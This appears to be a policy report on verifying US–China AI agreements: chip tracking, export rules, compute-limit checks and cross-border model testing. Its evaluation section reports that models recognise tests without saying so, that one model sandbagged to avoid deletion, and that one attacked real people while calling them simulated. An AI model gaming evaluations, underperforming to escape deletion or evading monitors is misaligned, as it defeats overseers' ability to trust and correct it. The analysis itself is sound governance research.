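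The Chip Security Act, the main American bill on the subject, is less strict than its reputation. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, in a version that does not require companies to install location tracking or remote shutdown, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*. The committee's text gives the Commerce Department a year to require a mechanism that shows whether chips have been diverted. Either on-site audits or location checks would qualify. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the audits are only "periodic", so a smuggler who knew the schedule could prepare for them.

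The act is not yet law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by 3 December congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century.

In March the chip industry's trade association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected that the tracking requirements were "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster said in an interview that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

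On 30 November Nvidia went further and said it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to run its monitoring software. Nvidia will use the software to verify the identity and location of their chips when the Commerce Department inspects them, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The software is still not an off switch, and customers will know about it. But Nvidia defended such tools in 2025 as optional, and some of its foreign customers must now run them, so Chinese officials will probably give less weight to its future assurances.

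### The remote access rule of November 2026

Location checks also do not detect remote rental, the legal alternative to smuggling. A Chinese company can rent chips in a Malaysian data centre over the internet, and the checks will correctly show that the chips are in Malaysia.

The Commerce Department addressed this with a rule released on 16 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will give Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The threshold is roughly the capacity of 750 H100 or H200 chips, The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports. Companies already providing more than that have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences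 for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

The department had advised that renting out computing power was outside its export rules, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes. Enforcing the new rule depends on knowing who the customers are. Suppliers must ask whether a data centre serves companies with Chinese owners, and must treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. These checks are more intrusive than measuring a delay, and they happen mostly in third countries.

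China's commerce ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction and firm opposition" the next day. According to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*, the ministry said the rule broke understandings between the two presidents and threatened chip supply chains, and that China would take countermeasures to protect its "sovereignty, security and development interests" if Washington persisted. On 4 December, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun accused the United States of building a "technological iron curtain" with its export controls.

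These statements concern access to chips and do not reject verification, but the rule may still have damaged the prospects for verification. The Commerce Department said the rule was written "at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, and Treasury Secretary Bessent also leads the American side of the AI dialogue. Chinese negotiators therefore have reason to doubt that Washington keeps AI safety separate from chip controls. Washington would also link the two if it traded access to chips for safety commitments.

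### Would China accept a device that both sides designed?

Most of the evidence suggests that China objects more to how the United States wants to use location verification than to the measurement of a chip's location. The Chip Security Act would require a security mechanism only for exported chips. American companies would not have to tell China anything about the much larger number of chips in the United States.

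A reciprocal system could remove that imbalance. Each country would declare its large data centres, and the chips inside would answer challenges from landmark servers that both sides had examined. The system would report only whether a chip was at its declared site, and could not disable the chip. China has accepted a comparable arrangement by hosting seismic stations under the nuclear test ban treaty, though it was slow to get them certified.

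Avellar and Grunewald think that export enforcement could be used to test tools later used to monitor international agreements, but the technology would need more adapting than this suggests. To enforce export controls, a regulator only needs to establish that a chip is not in China, and IAPS estimates that several dozen landmarks worldwide would be enough. Under an agreement, China would be entitled to have the chips, and the verifier would need to confirm that they were at a particular site. The best methods have a typical error of less than 10 kilometres, but only with many landmarks nearby.

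Checking the location of chips in Chinese data centres would mean having landmarks in China. IAPS warns that the Chinese military could take them over and cites research in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks moved a device's apparent position by about 700 kilometres. China would have the same worry about landmarks in Virginia or Texas.

More secure hardware would make cheating harder but might revive China's fear of remote control. Scher and Thiergart discuss a proposed tamper-resistant processor, called a FlexHEG, that would sit alongside an AI chip and could run location checks. They add that a sufficiently secure FlexHEG would make those checks unnecessary, because it could enforce rules on the chip wherever the chip was. That ability would help treaty designers, but it is close to what the Cyberspace Administration said it feared. China would find it easier to accept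 a simple device that can only report a location, even if that device were easier to fool.

The system would also have to cover Chinese chips. Alibaba is training its next flagship model on chips it designed itself, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's, according to Gulf News. A feature found only in Nvidia products will reveal less and less about Chinese AI. China might find it easier to put a jointly agreed device in its own chips, since it would not have to trust American hardware. The United States would then have to verify that chips made in China reported accurately.

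## How could one country check the other's data centres and training runs?

Suppose the United States and China agreed to declare every training run above 10^27 FLOP (arithmetic operations). Each would want evidence that the other's declarations were true and complete. That would require knowing where the other country's AI chips are and how it uses them, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a short version of Scher and Thiergart's report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Researchers have proposed several methods, from satellite pictures to repeating parts of the computation, but none would be enough alone.

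The figure of 10^27 comes from real proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight plans for international AI agreements, four of which set an outright limit on training. Two set it at 10^27, one at 10^25 and one at 10^24. The lower limits would be harder to verify because they would also forbid smaller runs.

### The size of the forbidden run

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second at full speed. Real training is slower because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Using ordinary training software, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, measured about 40% of full speed on eight H100s and 27% on 48. So 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip is a reasonable assumption, if a slightly generous one. The run would then need:

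10^27 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^12 chip-seconds

That is about 29 million chip-days, which a cheat could divide up in different ways.

| Chips used | Time needed | Power drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7.9 years | 10 MW |
| 100,000 | 289 days | 100 MW |
| 1,000,000 | 29 days | 1,000 MW |

The power column is based on Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 10 megawatts per 10,000 H100s. The run uses about 700 gigawatt-hours of electricity in every row. A country would need something like 100,000 chips to finish a secret model before it was out of date.

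### Satellites and electricity records

Satellites can find a large data centre without the other country's permission, mainly by its cooling equipment. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, analysts look for the huge chillers, then estimate the site's capacity from images, permits and hardware specifications.

Smaller sites are much harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten write that a 10-megawatt site could fit into about 2,000 square metres but would need cooling towers, which are rare on buildings that small. They cite a test in which image-recognition software found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips uses the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre shipping container.

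Public tracking of AI data centres has improved quickly. Koopmanschap and Barten reported in July that Epoch AI had located sites holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. By September, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, at 86 sites. Epoch AI relies partly on permits and company disclosures, which are probably harder to get in China. Intelligence agencies can presumably do better, and IFP wants American agencies to combine satellite and infrared images with intercepted signals, informants and records of chip sales.

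Even a perfect picture of a data centre would not show what its chips are doing. Epoch AI acknowledges in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that it may not know who uses a site or how much. A utility could report a constant load of 100 megawatts, but that would not prove the site is used for AI, since some cryptocurrency mines draw several times as much. This check would also require the utility's cooperation.

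Satellite monitoring is still the most mature of these measures, and it reveals little that a rival cannot already see. It would push anyone trying to cheat towards hiding a banned training run in a declared data centre or splitting it among many small ones.

### Counting the chips

The run still takes 2.5 trillion chip-seconds however a cheat splits it up, so most plans try to track the chips as well as the buildings. The idea goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which set out a full system for verifying limits on training. Shavit proposed recording who owns each specialised AI chip from the time it leaves the factory. Governments could do this because the supply chain has so few companies. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and one makes the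 most advanced chipmaking machines.

An inventory would reveal how much compute each country has and where it is. Both militaries might consider that sensitive, but the inventory would not expose any models, data or code.

Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips would be more reliable than searching for secret data centres. They add that export controls make tracking easier by keeping chips in fewer countries, an argument Chinese negotiators are unlikely to welcome. To track chips made in China, the United States would need production records from Chinese factories.

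The chips already sold are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that public information links 15.7 million of the 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner. They expect researchers could trace most of the others, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A million H100s could finish the forbidden run in 29 days. One government is very unlikely to secretly control all the missing chips, but it would need only a tenth of them to finish the run within a year.

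### Inspecting a random sample

Inspectors would not have to examine every chip on the list. If a share *q* of the chips took part in the forbidden run and inspectors examined *n* chips chosen at random, the probability of finding at least one would be:

P = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If 1% of the chips were misused, inspectors who checked 300 at random would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one. The number they need to check depends on the share of chips misused and hardly at all on the total. If only 0.1% were misused, they would need to check about 3,000 for the same confidence.

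In the 289-day example, 1% would mean 100,000 misused chips out of 10 million. A country with a million chips would have to misuse 10% of them to reach the same number, and a sample of 29 chips would be enough.

These figures assume that the list is complete, that the host cannot influence which chips the inspectors pick, and that a misused chip keeps some evidence of what it did. Chips don't normally keep such evidence, so Shavit wanted each chip's built-in software to save a hash of the model in the chip's memory at random times. A hash is a short code that matches the original data but does not reveal it. The owner would have to show inspectors which declared training run each hash came from.

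If chips stored one fingerprint every ten days on average, as Shavit suggests, a chip that spent 30 days on the forbidden run would have a 95% chance of holding at least one from that run. Inspectors would then need to sample about 315 chips instead of 300. But fingerprints from the first 10^27 operations would look like those of a permitted run, so Shavit guarantees detection only for runs at least twice the limit. The two governments could allow for this by setting the detection threshold at half the limit.

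The number of inspectors would be manageable. Shavit calculated that about 232 inspectors would have a 90% chance of catching any training run of 10^25 FLOP within a month of its completion, assuming 10 million chips worldwide. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. On the same assumptions, catching a run of 10^27 FLOP would take only about 2,300 chip checks a year, which three inspectors could do.

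Scher and Thiergart say the visits could start immediately. Inspectors would count the chips in each declared data centre and install cameras to make sure none were removed. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests starting with trial audits that cover only the largest clusters and are designed to protect trade secrets. Shavit's fingerprints would take longer to introduce, because many chips already in use lack the necessary security features.

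Inspectors inside a data centre would inevitably see things other than serial numbers, such as how a company connects its machines. Shavit suggests that hosts who find this unacceptable could instead remove the storage drives and send the selected chips to a neutral site.

### Measuring power inside a declared site

A power meter could help to identify training. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Answering users' questions produces a less regular pattern.

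Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested this idea on simulated data in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. A meter on the building's supply that took at least two readings a second detected 96% or more of undisguised training runs, with a false alarm rate of 1%. The best disguise they tried hid up to 73% of five-minute readings, but the method still caught at least 87% of those runs over a day. In small-scale training, the operator also needed 93–267% more compute to get an equally good model while using the disguise. If that held at full scale, the 289-day run would take about 560 to 1,060 days.

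In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and took ten million readings a second. Their software identified whether the chip was training a model, running one to answer questions or doing non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models that were new to it. It initially missed many runs that used the hardest disguise they tried, but an extra test raised detection to at least 98%.

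Both methods depend on knowing what training looks like. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead recorded a chip doing its declared work and flagged anything that looked different. This caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But if the operator contaminated the original recording, the method could miss hidden training without any sign of a problem, so the verifier would have to supervise that recording closely.

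These results are better than Scher and Thiergart expected in 2024, when they thought it would probably be difficult to classify a chip's work from its power use. But the physical tests used one chip rather than 100,000, and none of the methods measures the size of a training run. The methods could show that a data centre declared as serving customers was training a model. The site's total electricity use would then give a rough upper limit on how much training it had done, because a site that had used much less than 700 gigawatt-hours could not have completed the run on H100s.

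Fast probes could also leak the host's secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies in which attackers used similar physical signals to recover model designs, model weights and users' text. A slow meter outside the computer hall would reveal much less, and Kimpson and his co-authors found that slow meters may be good enough.

### Limiting or recording network traffic

Chips that train a model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, while a chatbot's answers take up very little. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest that inspectors let chips communicate quickly within groups of 128 but allow only a slow connection between groups. Each group could still serve users, but the groups could not train efficiently together. One group working alone would need more than 600 years for the forbidden run.

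This would require physical access to install and watch the equipment, but no access to code. Scher and Thiergart think minor changes to existing technology would probably be enough. The slow connection would also protect the model weights. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* calculates that copying a model with 70 billion parameters at 5 kilobits a second would take over three years. The method would not suit a site permitted to train large models, because it would stop the permitted run too.

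A network tap records traffic instead of limiting it. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed one for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world:

1. The device computes a hash of the data passing through and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
2. The host keeps the original data.
3. The verifier later picks some hashes at random, and the host has to supply the matching originals to a secure facility.
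4. Computers there check whether the data fit the work that the host declared.

A simple device that splits the light in an optical cable gives the host its own copy of everything sent to the verifier. The host can therefore make sure that no secrets are leaving, and neither side has to trust the other's processors. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, by the same arithmetic as for chips.

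Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Their design would not directly detect a secret training run inside the data centre, which is an important gap. It would only make it hard to get the finished model out through the cables. Taps between the chips could cover more, but would involve much more data.

Pilot projects have begun. amodo is building a system that combines network taps with repeated computation on a rack of H200s. It also describes work at Lucid Computing, a startup testing verification equipment on H100 servers. A government-funded team there tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the results, including failures.

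### Repeating parts of a declared run

A developer could declare a small training run and secretly carry out a larger one. To guard against this, a verifier could repeat randomly chosen parts of the declared run. The developer would keep the code, the training data and copies of the model saved at regular intervals. The verifier would load one copy, repeat the training that followed and compare the result with the next copy.

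*SciCheck* (2026) adds a requirement that the developer submit hashes of the saved versions before anyone draws the sample, so the developer can't prepare only the parts that the verifier will check. If 1% of the parts were false, repeating a sample of 300 would again expose at least one false part with 95% probability. For a declared run of 10^27 FLOP divided into a million parts, this would take 1,000 H100s about nine days. If the developer had divided the run into only 10,000 parts, the same check would take more than two years.

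Checking a training run by repeating it is difficult because different chips round numbers in different orders, so even an honest repetition does not give exactly the same result. Donaghy and colleagues solved this by fixing the order of every calculation. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters, and anyone can now reproduce any step of its training exactly on several kinds of ordinary hardware. But the training took about five times as long as usual, which would turn a 289-day run into one of about four years. The model also took only about a two-hundred-thousandth as much computation to train as a run of 10^27 FLOP.

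The method in *SciCheck* tolerates small differences, which avoids that drawback. Donaghy and colleagues object that a tolerant check could miss a few altered training examples, which may be enough to plant a hidden behaviour in a model. This objection is serious if the agreement concerns what the model learned, but it matters much less for a limit on size, because a cheat would have to hide an enormous amount of computation.

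Repeating a training run to check it could reveal more than any other measure, because whoever does it needs the developer's code, data and model weights. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes a neutral data centre that both countries would build and guard together. It would run the checks and release only the results. Nobody has built one, and the two governments would first have to agree on where to put it.

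Repeating declared runs would also help to rule out undeclared ones. Scher and Thiergart call this "compute accounting". Each country would show what its chips had been doing, until too little unexplained time remained for a violation. A million H100s can perform about 1.26 × 10^28 useful operations in a year, so a run of 10^27 operations would take about 8% of their time. A country that accounted for more than 92% of that time would have shown that its declared chips did not complete such a run that year. With 10 million chips, it would have to account for more than 99%.

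### What would break these calculations

More efficient algorithms are the most serious threat. If developers learned to build an equally capable model with a tenth of the compute, they would need only 10^26 FLOP. The run would be legal under the agreement, and 10,000 chips could finish it in 289 days. The governments could lower the limit to 10^26, but they would then have to look for 10-megawatt sites, which are close to the smallest that satellites can reliably find. Another tenfold improvement would reduce the number of chips needed to 1,000.

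Spreading a training run over many sites would also make it harder to detect. A cheat could put 100,000 chips in 100 buildings, each with 1,000 chips and ordinary-looking chillers. Developers now prefer large sites, but Scher and Thiergart warn that a ban would give cheats a reason to use many small ones despite the inconvenience. Harack and colleagues assume, to be cautious, that training over many sites will become almost as efficient as training in one. Network limits could stop declared sites from being combined for a single run. To find hidden sites, the two countries would have to rely mostly on chip records and informants.

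Growth in computing capacity would also make a fixed limit harder to check. Epoch AI finds that the power capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. As countries add chips, a run of 10^27 FLOP takes up a smaller share of their total capacity, so random sampling and compute accounting have to become more precise.

If read literally, a limit set in FLOP (floating-point operations) would not count whole-number arithmetic, which Donaghy and colleagues used for much of their training. A country could also take an existing model and train it further, and one of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten examined has a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for this. Shavit points out that if a forbidden model did get out, people could copy it undetectably and run it on ordinary graphics cards.

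### How soon could any of this work?

The main studies give different answers, partly because they make different assumptions about how much access governments would allow.

| Study | What could start soon | What would take longer |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart (2024) | Visits to count chips and install cameras | Most other methods, which need years of research |
| Baker and colleagues (2025) | Whistleblower schemes, interviews and intelligence work | Chip features, network taps and power sensors that a state could not get around |
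| Harack and colleagues (2025) | Perhaps some devices outside the chips, after several months of focused work | Reliable rules for data centres: not possible now, but possible after five years of serious effort |
| IFP (2026) | Large-scale inspections, or shutting data centres down | All the less intrusive technologies |

Scher and Thiergart are optimistic about the near term because they assume governments will let inspectors in. Harack and colleagues look for methods that would work even in data centres with military secrets, which helps explain why they expect to wait longer.

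Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, three technical and three based on personnel, and think each could verify compliance alone if fully developed. Harack and colleagues, however, consider staff interviews and similar methods too unreliable to be the main support of an agreement. Whistleblowers might be especially scarce in a secret government project, where staff would be carefully chosen and could face severe punishment.

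The two studies also differ on chips. Baker and colleagues think that security features inside the chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. Harack and colleagues doubt that a country could prove that a new feature had no hidden purpose, because nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. That doubt seems justified for the United States and China, since Beijing already suspects that Nvidia's chips have backdoors and Washington would be at least as suspicious of Huawei's.

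Koopmanschap and Barten are more confident about known data centres, because inspectors could always switch off the power if other methods failed. They consider hidden sites the weakest point. But they don't address sovereignty, and a right to switch off another country's data centres would be very hard to negotiate.

The 2026 experiments are progress, but researchers have tested the equipment only on single chips and racks, not on a whole data centre. If the two countries signed an agreement in 2027, they would still have to depend mainly on inspectors and intelligence agencies.

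### What a state wary of inspectors might accept

Satellite monitoring needs no consent, although in the test ban talks China objected to inspections based on other countries' intelligence. Of the measures that need consent, a slow power meter outside the computer hall would probably be the easiest to accept. A network tap that sends only hashes would probably be the next easiest, because the host could check everything that left the building. Harack and colleagues point out that such devices do not need the most advanced chips, so the two countries could make the parts together in older factories. Sending sampled chips to a neutral site would also keep foreign inspectors out, but the host would have to give up working chips for a while.

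Visits to data centres would be harder to accept, and so would repeating training runs, even in a neutral facility. Yet visits are the measure that could start soonest. Waiting for better instruments would allow a less intrusive agreement, but more efficient algorithms could make forbidden runs harder to find in the meantime.

The Cyberspace Administration's suspicions about Nvidia concerned features inside the chip, so Shavit's fingerprinting software would probably revive them. A meter on a power cable would be less likely to do so because it could not control anything. China could also begin by checking its own companies, as the Chinese and Western scientists in Venice suggested, and have its own officials install jointly designed meters in Chinese data centres. The United States would still need a way to confirm that the meters were connected to the right cables.

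## Could each side test the other's models or send evaluators into its laboratories?

Each country can already test some of the other's released models, and the US government has tested several Chinese ones. Evaluators inside a laboratory could learn much more, but each government would have to give its rival access to its companies' laboratories that it does not routinely have itself. American officials also accuse Chinese companies of copying American models through ordinary user accounts, so they are unlikely to welcome Chinese evaluators with better access.

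Some agreements would require each side to test the other's models, because power meters and chip records can show how much computing a country has done, but not whether the resulting model could help someone break into a power grid.

### Three degrees of access

The easiest step is to share test methods. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government testing body, assesses alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended. The United States and nine other governments exchange test methods through an international network, according to *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security commentary by a former State Department official. China is not a member. Shared methods would help each government interpret the other's scores, but they would not establish anything about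 a particular model. They could also help a company cheat, because a developer who knows the questions can train a model on the answers.

Testing released models goes further. The tester uses the company's online service or downloads the model weights if the company has published them. Such a test can prove that a model has a dangerous ability but can hardly prove that it lacks one. In July 2026 British and American government testers had Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, attack a simulated corporate network. It completed all 32 steps of the attack in one of ten attempts, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). If the testers had run only five of those attempts, they would have had an even chance of missing the success. Tests of released models also come too late to affect training, and they miss any model that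 a company keeps for its own use.

Evaluators inside a laboratory could fill both gaps. Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst interviewed by The Indian Express, describes Dario Amodei's proposal as continuing access to training, with checkpoints that take effect when a model shows specified dangerous abilities. This access could let evaluators verify compliance with a rule about training itself, such as a duty to pause once a model can improve its own successor. But evaluators in one laboratory would not see a secret project elsewhere, so the two countries would still need to check data centres.

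### Models that recognise a test

Models increasingly detect when they are being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in UK AISI's tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions. It also describes a model that worked out all the correct answers, then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion.

In the worst case, a model behaves perfectly whenever it detects a test. Suppose it gives dangerous help 10% of the time in ordinary use and detects 80% of tests. Evaluators would then see dangerous help in only 2% of tests (10% × 0.2), and the model would pass under an agreement that allowed 3%. Evaluators could correct the result if they knew how often the model detected tests, but they can't rely on the model's own reports for that figure.

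Chinese models have developed the same ability. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, placed models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu (Z.ai) in fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or continued operation. Within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognising such tests to doing so nearly as often as American ones. DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional.

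Evaluations are less reliable at every level of access if a model can recognise when it is being tested. If governments publish their test methods, future models may learn from them to recognise tests. Someone who tests a model through an online service may see its answers but not its reasoning. Evaluators inside a laboratory can read the reasoning and compare the model's test results with its everyday work for the company, but they could still miss that the model had recognised a test if it didn't mention it.

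A model may also believe it is in a simulation when it is not. During a UK AISI cyber test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think that nothing is real. If Chinese officials had been running the test, the US government might have mistaken the attack for a Chinese one.

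A failed test is therefore much stronger evidence than a passed one. Tests would work better in an agreement where a dangerous result triggers restrictions than in one where a good result counts as proof of compliance.

### What Chinese regulators can see

China's binding rules are the Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, which took effect in 2023. Zhao explains that they require some companies to complete a filing and security assessment before launch, and let regulators inspect the training data, how people labelled it, and the algorithms. This gives Chinese officials more formal power over training than American federal officials have.

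The Interim Measures apply to companies that offer a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. Zhao points out that publishing a model's weights may not clearly count as offering a service. A model used only within a company would presumably fall outside the rules as well. The rules also do not provide for an independent evaluator to remain in a laboratory while a model is being trained.

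The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which a national standards committee published on 14 September 2026, comes closer to Amodei's concerns. Arab48 (2026) reports that it warns that models may deceive evaluators, hide their abilities and acquire outside resources without permission. Zhao adds that it lists self-improving AI systems as a risk and asks developers to check safety during training. The Chinese foreign ministry dismissed American warnings about AI as fear-mongering the same day, so Chinese specialists evidently share more of those worries than the ministry's words suggest. But the framework is guidance and gives nobody a right to enter a laboratory.

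Chinese agencies may also lack the expertise to use the powers they have. Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin write in the Slovenian newspaper Delo that oversight is split among the internet regulator, the industry and science ministries, the state planning commission and other bodies. Many of the best technical experts work at private institutes that cannot demand access to a company's most advanced models or its internal logs. China has a counterpart to the British and American testing bodies, the China AI Safety and Development Association. But Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* that it mainly represented China abroad and did not appear to be set up to test frontier models.

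The Chinese government can still enter the laboratories when it wants to. Lee and Hedlin report that it has sent officials from its internet regulator and planning commission to discuss possible limits on releasing the most advanced models.

Chinese companies publish few of their safety results. According to Arab48, the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 model releases by nine large Chinese companies and found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%. Only nine releases had results published by launch day. SemiAnalysis cautions that companies may have run tests without publishing them, but American officials would usually have no published results to consult.

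### What American officials can see

The main American commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. President Trump signed it with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. According to the text quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, each company should have four layers of controls and audits:

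1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.
2. An internal team makes sure that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the work and receives the auditor's reports.

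The external auditor resembles the evaluators that Amodei proposed, and Anthropic has already begun admitting some such evaluators. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no government-appointed auditor or common test method. The auditor checks whether a company's controls work as the company intended, so a company with weak controls could pass. The reports go to the company's board, not to the government.

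In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator for CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, is harsher about the accord. By law, CFIUS's agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The accord reads "we believe each company should" adopt the four layers, and the negotiator argues that no official could show that a company had violated such wording. The accord ends more firmly, with the companies "committed to doing this", but it sets no penalty.

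The US government can also test models itself if companies let it. Under a framework drawn up in the summer of 2026, companies may submit advanced models up to 30 days before release, Goryachev (2026) reports in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*. The government has kept the framework private, according to Nolan (2026), *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. That would make it hard to propose as a template for China. CAISI, the main US testing agency, has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart, Lee and Hedlin write. Yet American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, while British developers released one.

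No federal law requires American AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous abilities to the government, though some states have passed such laws. The accord does not require companies to notify regulators either. Chinese rules from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, according to Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*. China may therefore have a better legal basis than the United States for supplying information to the new incident channel, although its rules might not cover an AI failure that did not count as a cybersecurity incident.

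UK AISI tests leading models before and after release, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. It does so in partnership with the companies, and Britain is a close American ally. A Chinese agency would be asking for the same access without the trust given to an ally, and American rules do not yet give even American officials a right to that access.

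### The distillation dispute

American objections to Chinese evaluators would centre on theft, because the US government believes Chinese companies are already taking American technology on a huge scale. The main accusation is that they distil American models, which requires only the models' answers and not their weights. Many companies distil their own models, but American companies forbid outsiders to distil theirs.

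On 8 September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling U.S. companies' AI models. The agencies wrote that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), describes distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy. It alleges that they extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) from variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, often through proxy services that hide a user's location. Moonshot, for example, allegedly used data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

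Anthropic had already said in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Benin Web TV (2026) notes that no court has ruled on the agencies' claims. The advisory says DeepSeek collected its data between late 2024 and mid-2025, but its list of the models DeepSeek supposedly used includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The discrepancy looks more like careless dating than a reason to dismiss the whole accusation.

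China's commerce ministry had already answered similar charges on 27 July, when American officials were threatening sanctions. A spokesperson quoted in Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026) argued that Chinese companies release their models very soon after the American ones and that some Chinese models already lead, for instance in front-end coding. Kimi K3 had just topped a front-end coding ranking, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chinese AI model rivals ChatGPT, jolting Silicon Valley* (2026). But close release dates are weak evidence of independent work, because quick distillation could also produce them.

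In its reply of 9 September, reported by Xinhua, the ministry defended distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use to learn from one another. It accused Washington of politicising a commercial matter. Neither reply addressed the fraudulent accounts, the strongest part of the American case. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that the two governments could leave distillation to later meetings.

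Negotiators would find it difficult to leave distillation out of talks about testing, because evaluators and distillers both send a model large numbers of hard questions and want to see its reasoning. The American advisory recommends that companies look for unusual patterns of use and "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers. A Chinese evaluator who tested an American model through an ordinary account might trigger that defence and unknowingly record false results. The two governments would therefore have to agree to use registered accounts for testing and not to alter the answers those accounts receive.

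They could also limit the number of questions. A test with 100,000 exchanges would be less than 1% of the volume Anthropic complained about in February. But tests of AI agents use far more text than ordinary questions. The simulated network attack allowed Kimi K3 up to 100 million tokens per attempt, so ten attempts could use a billion tokens, which is close to the scale the American agencies describe as theft. Much of that would probably come from the model processing its own earlier work again. A company might accept the test if it could inspect the records afterwards.

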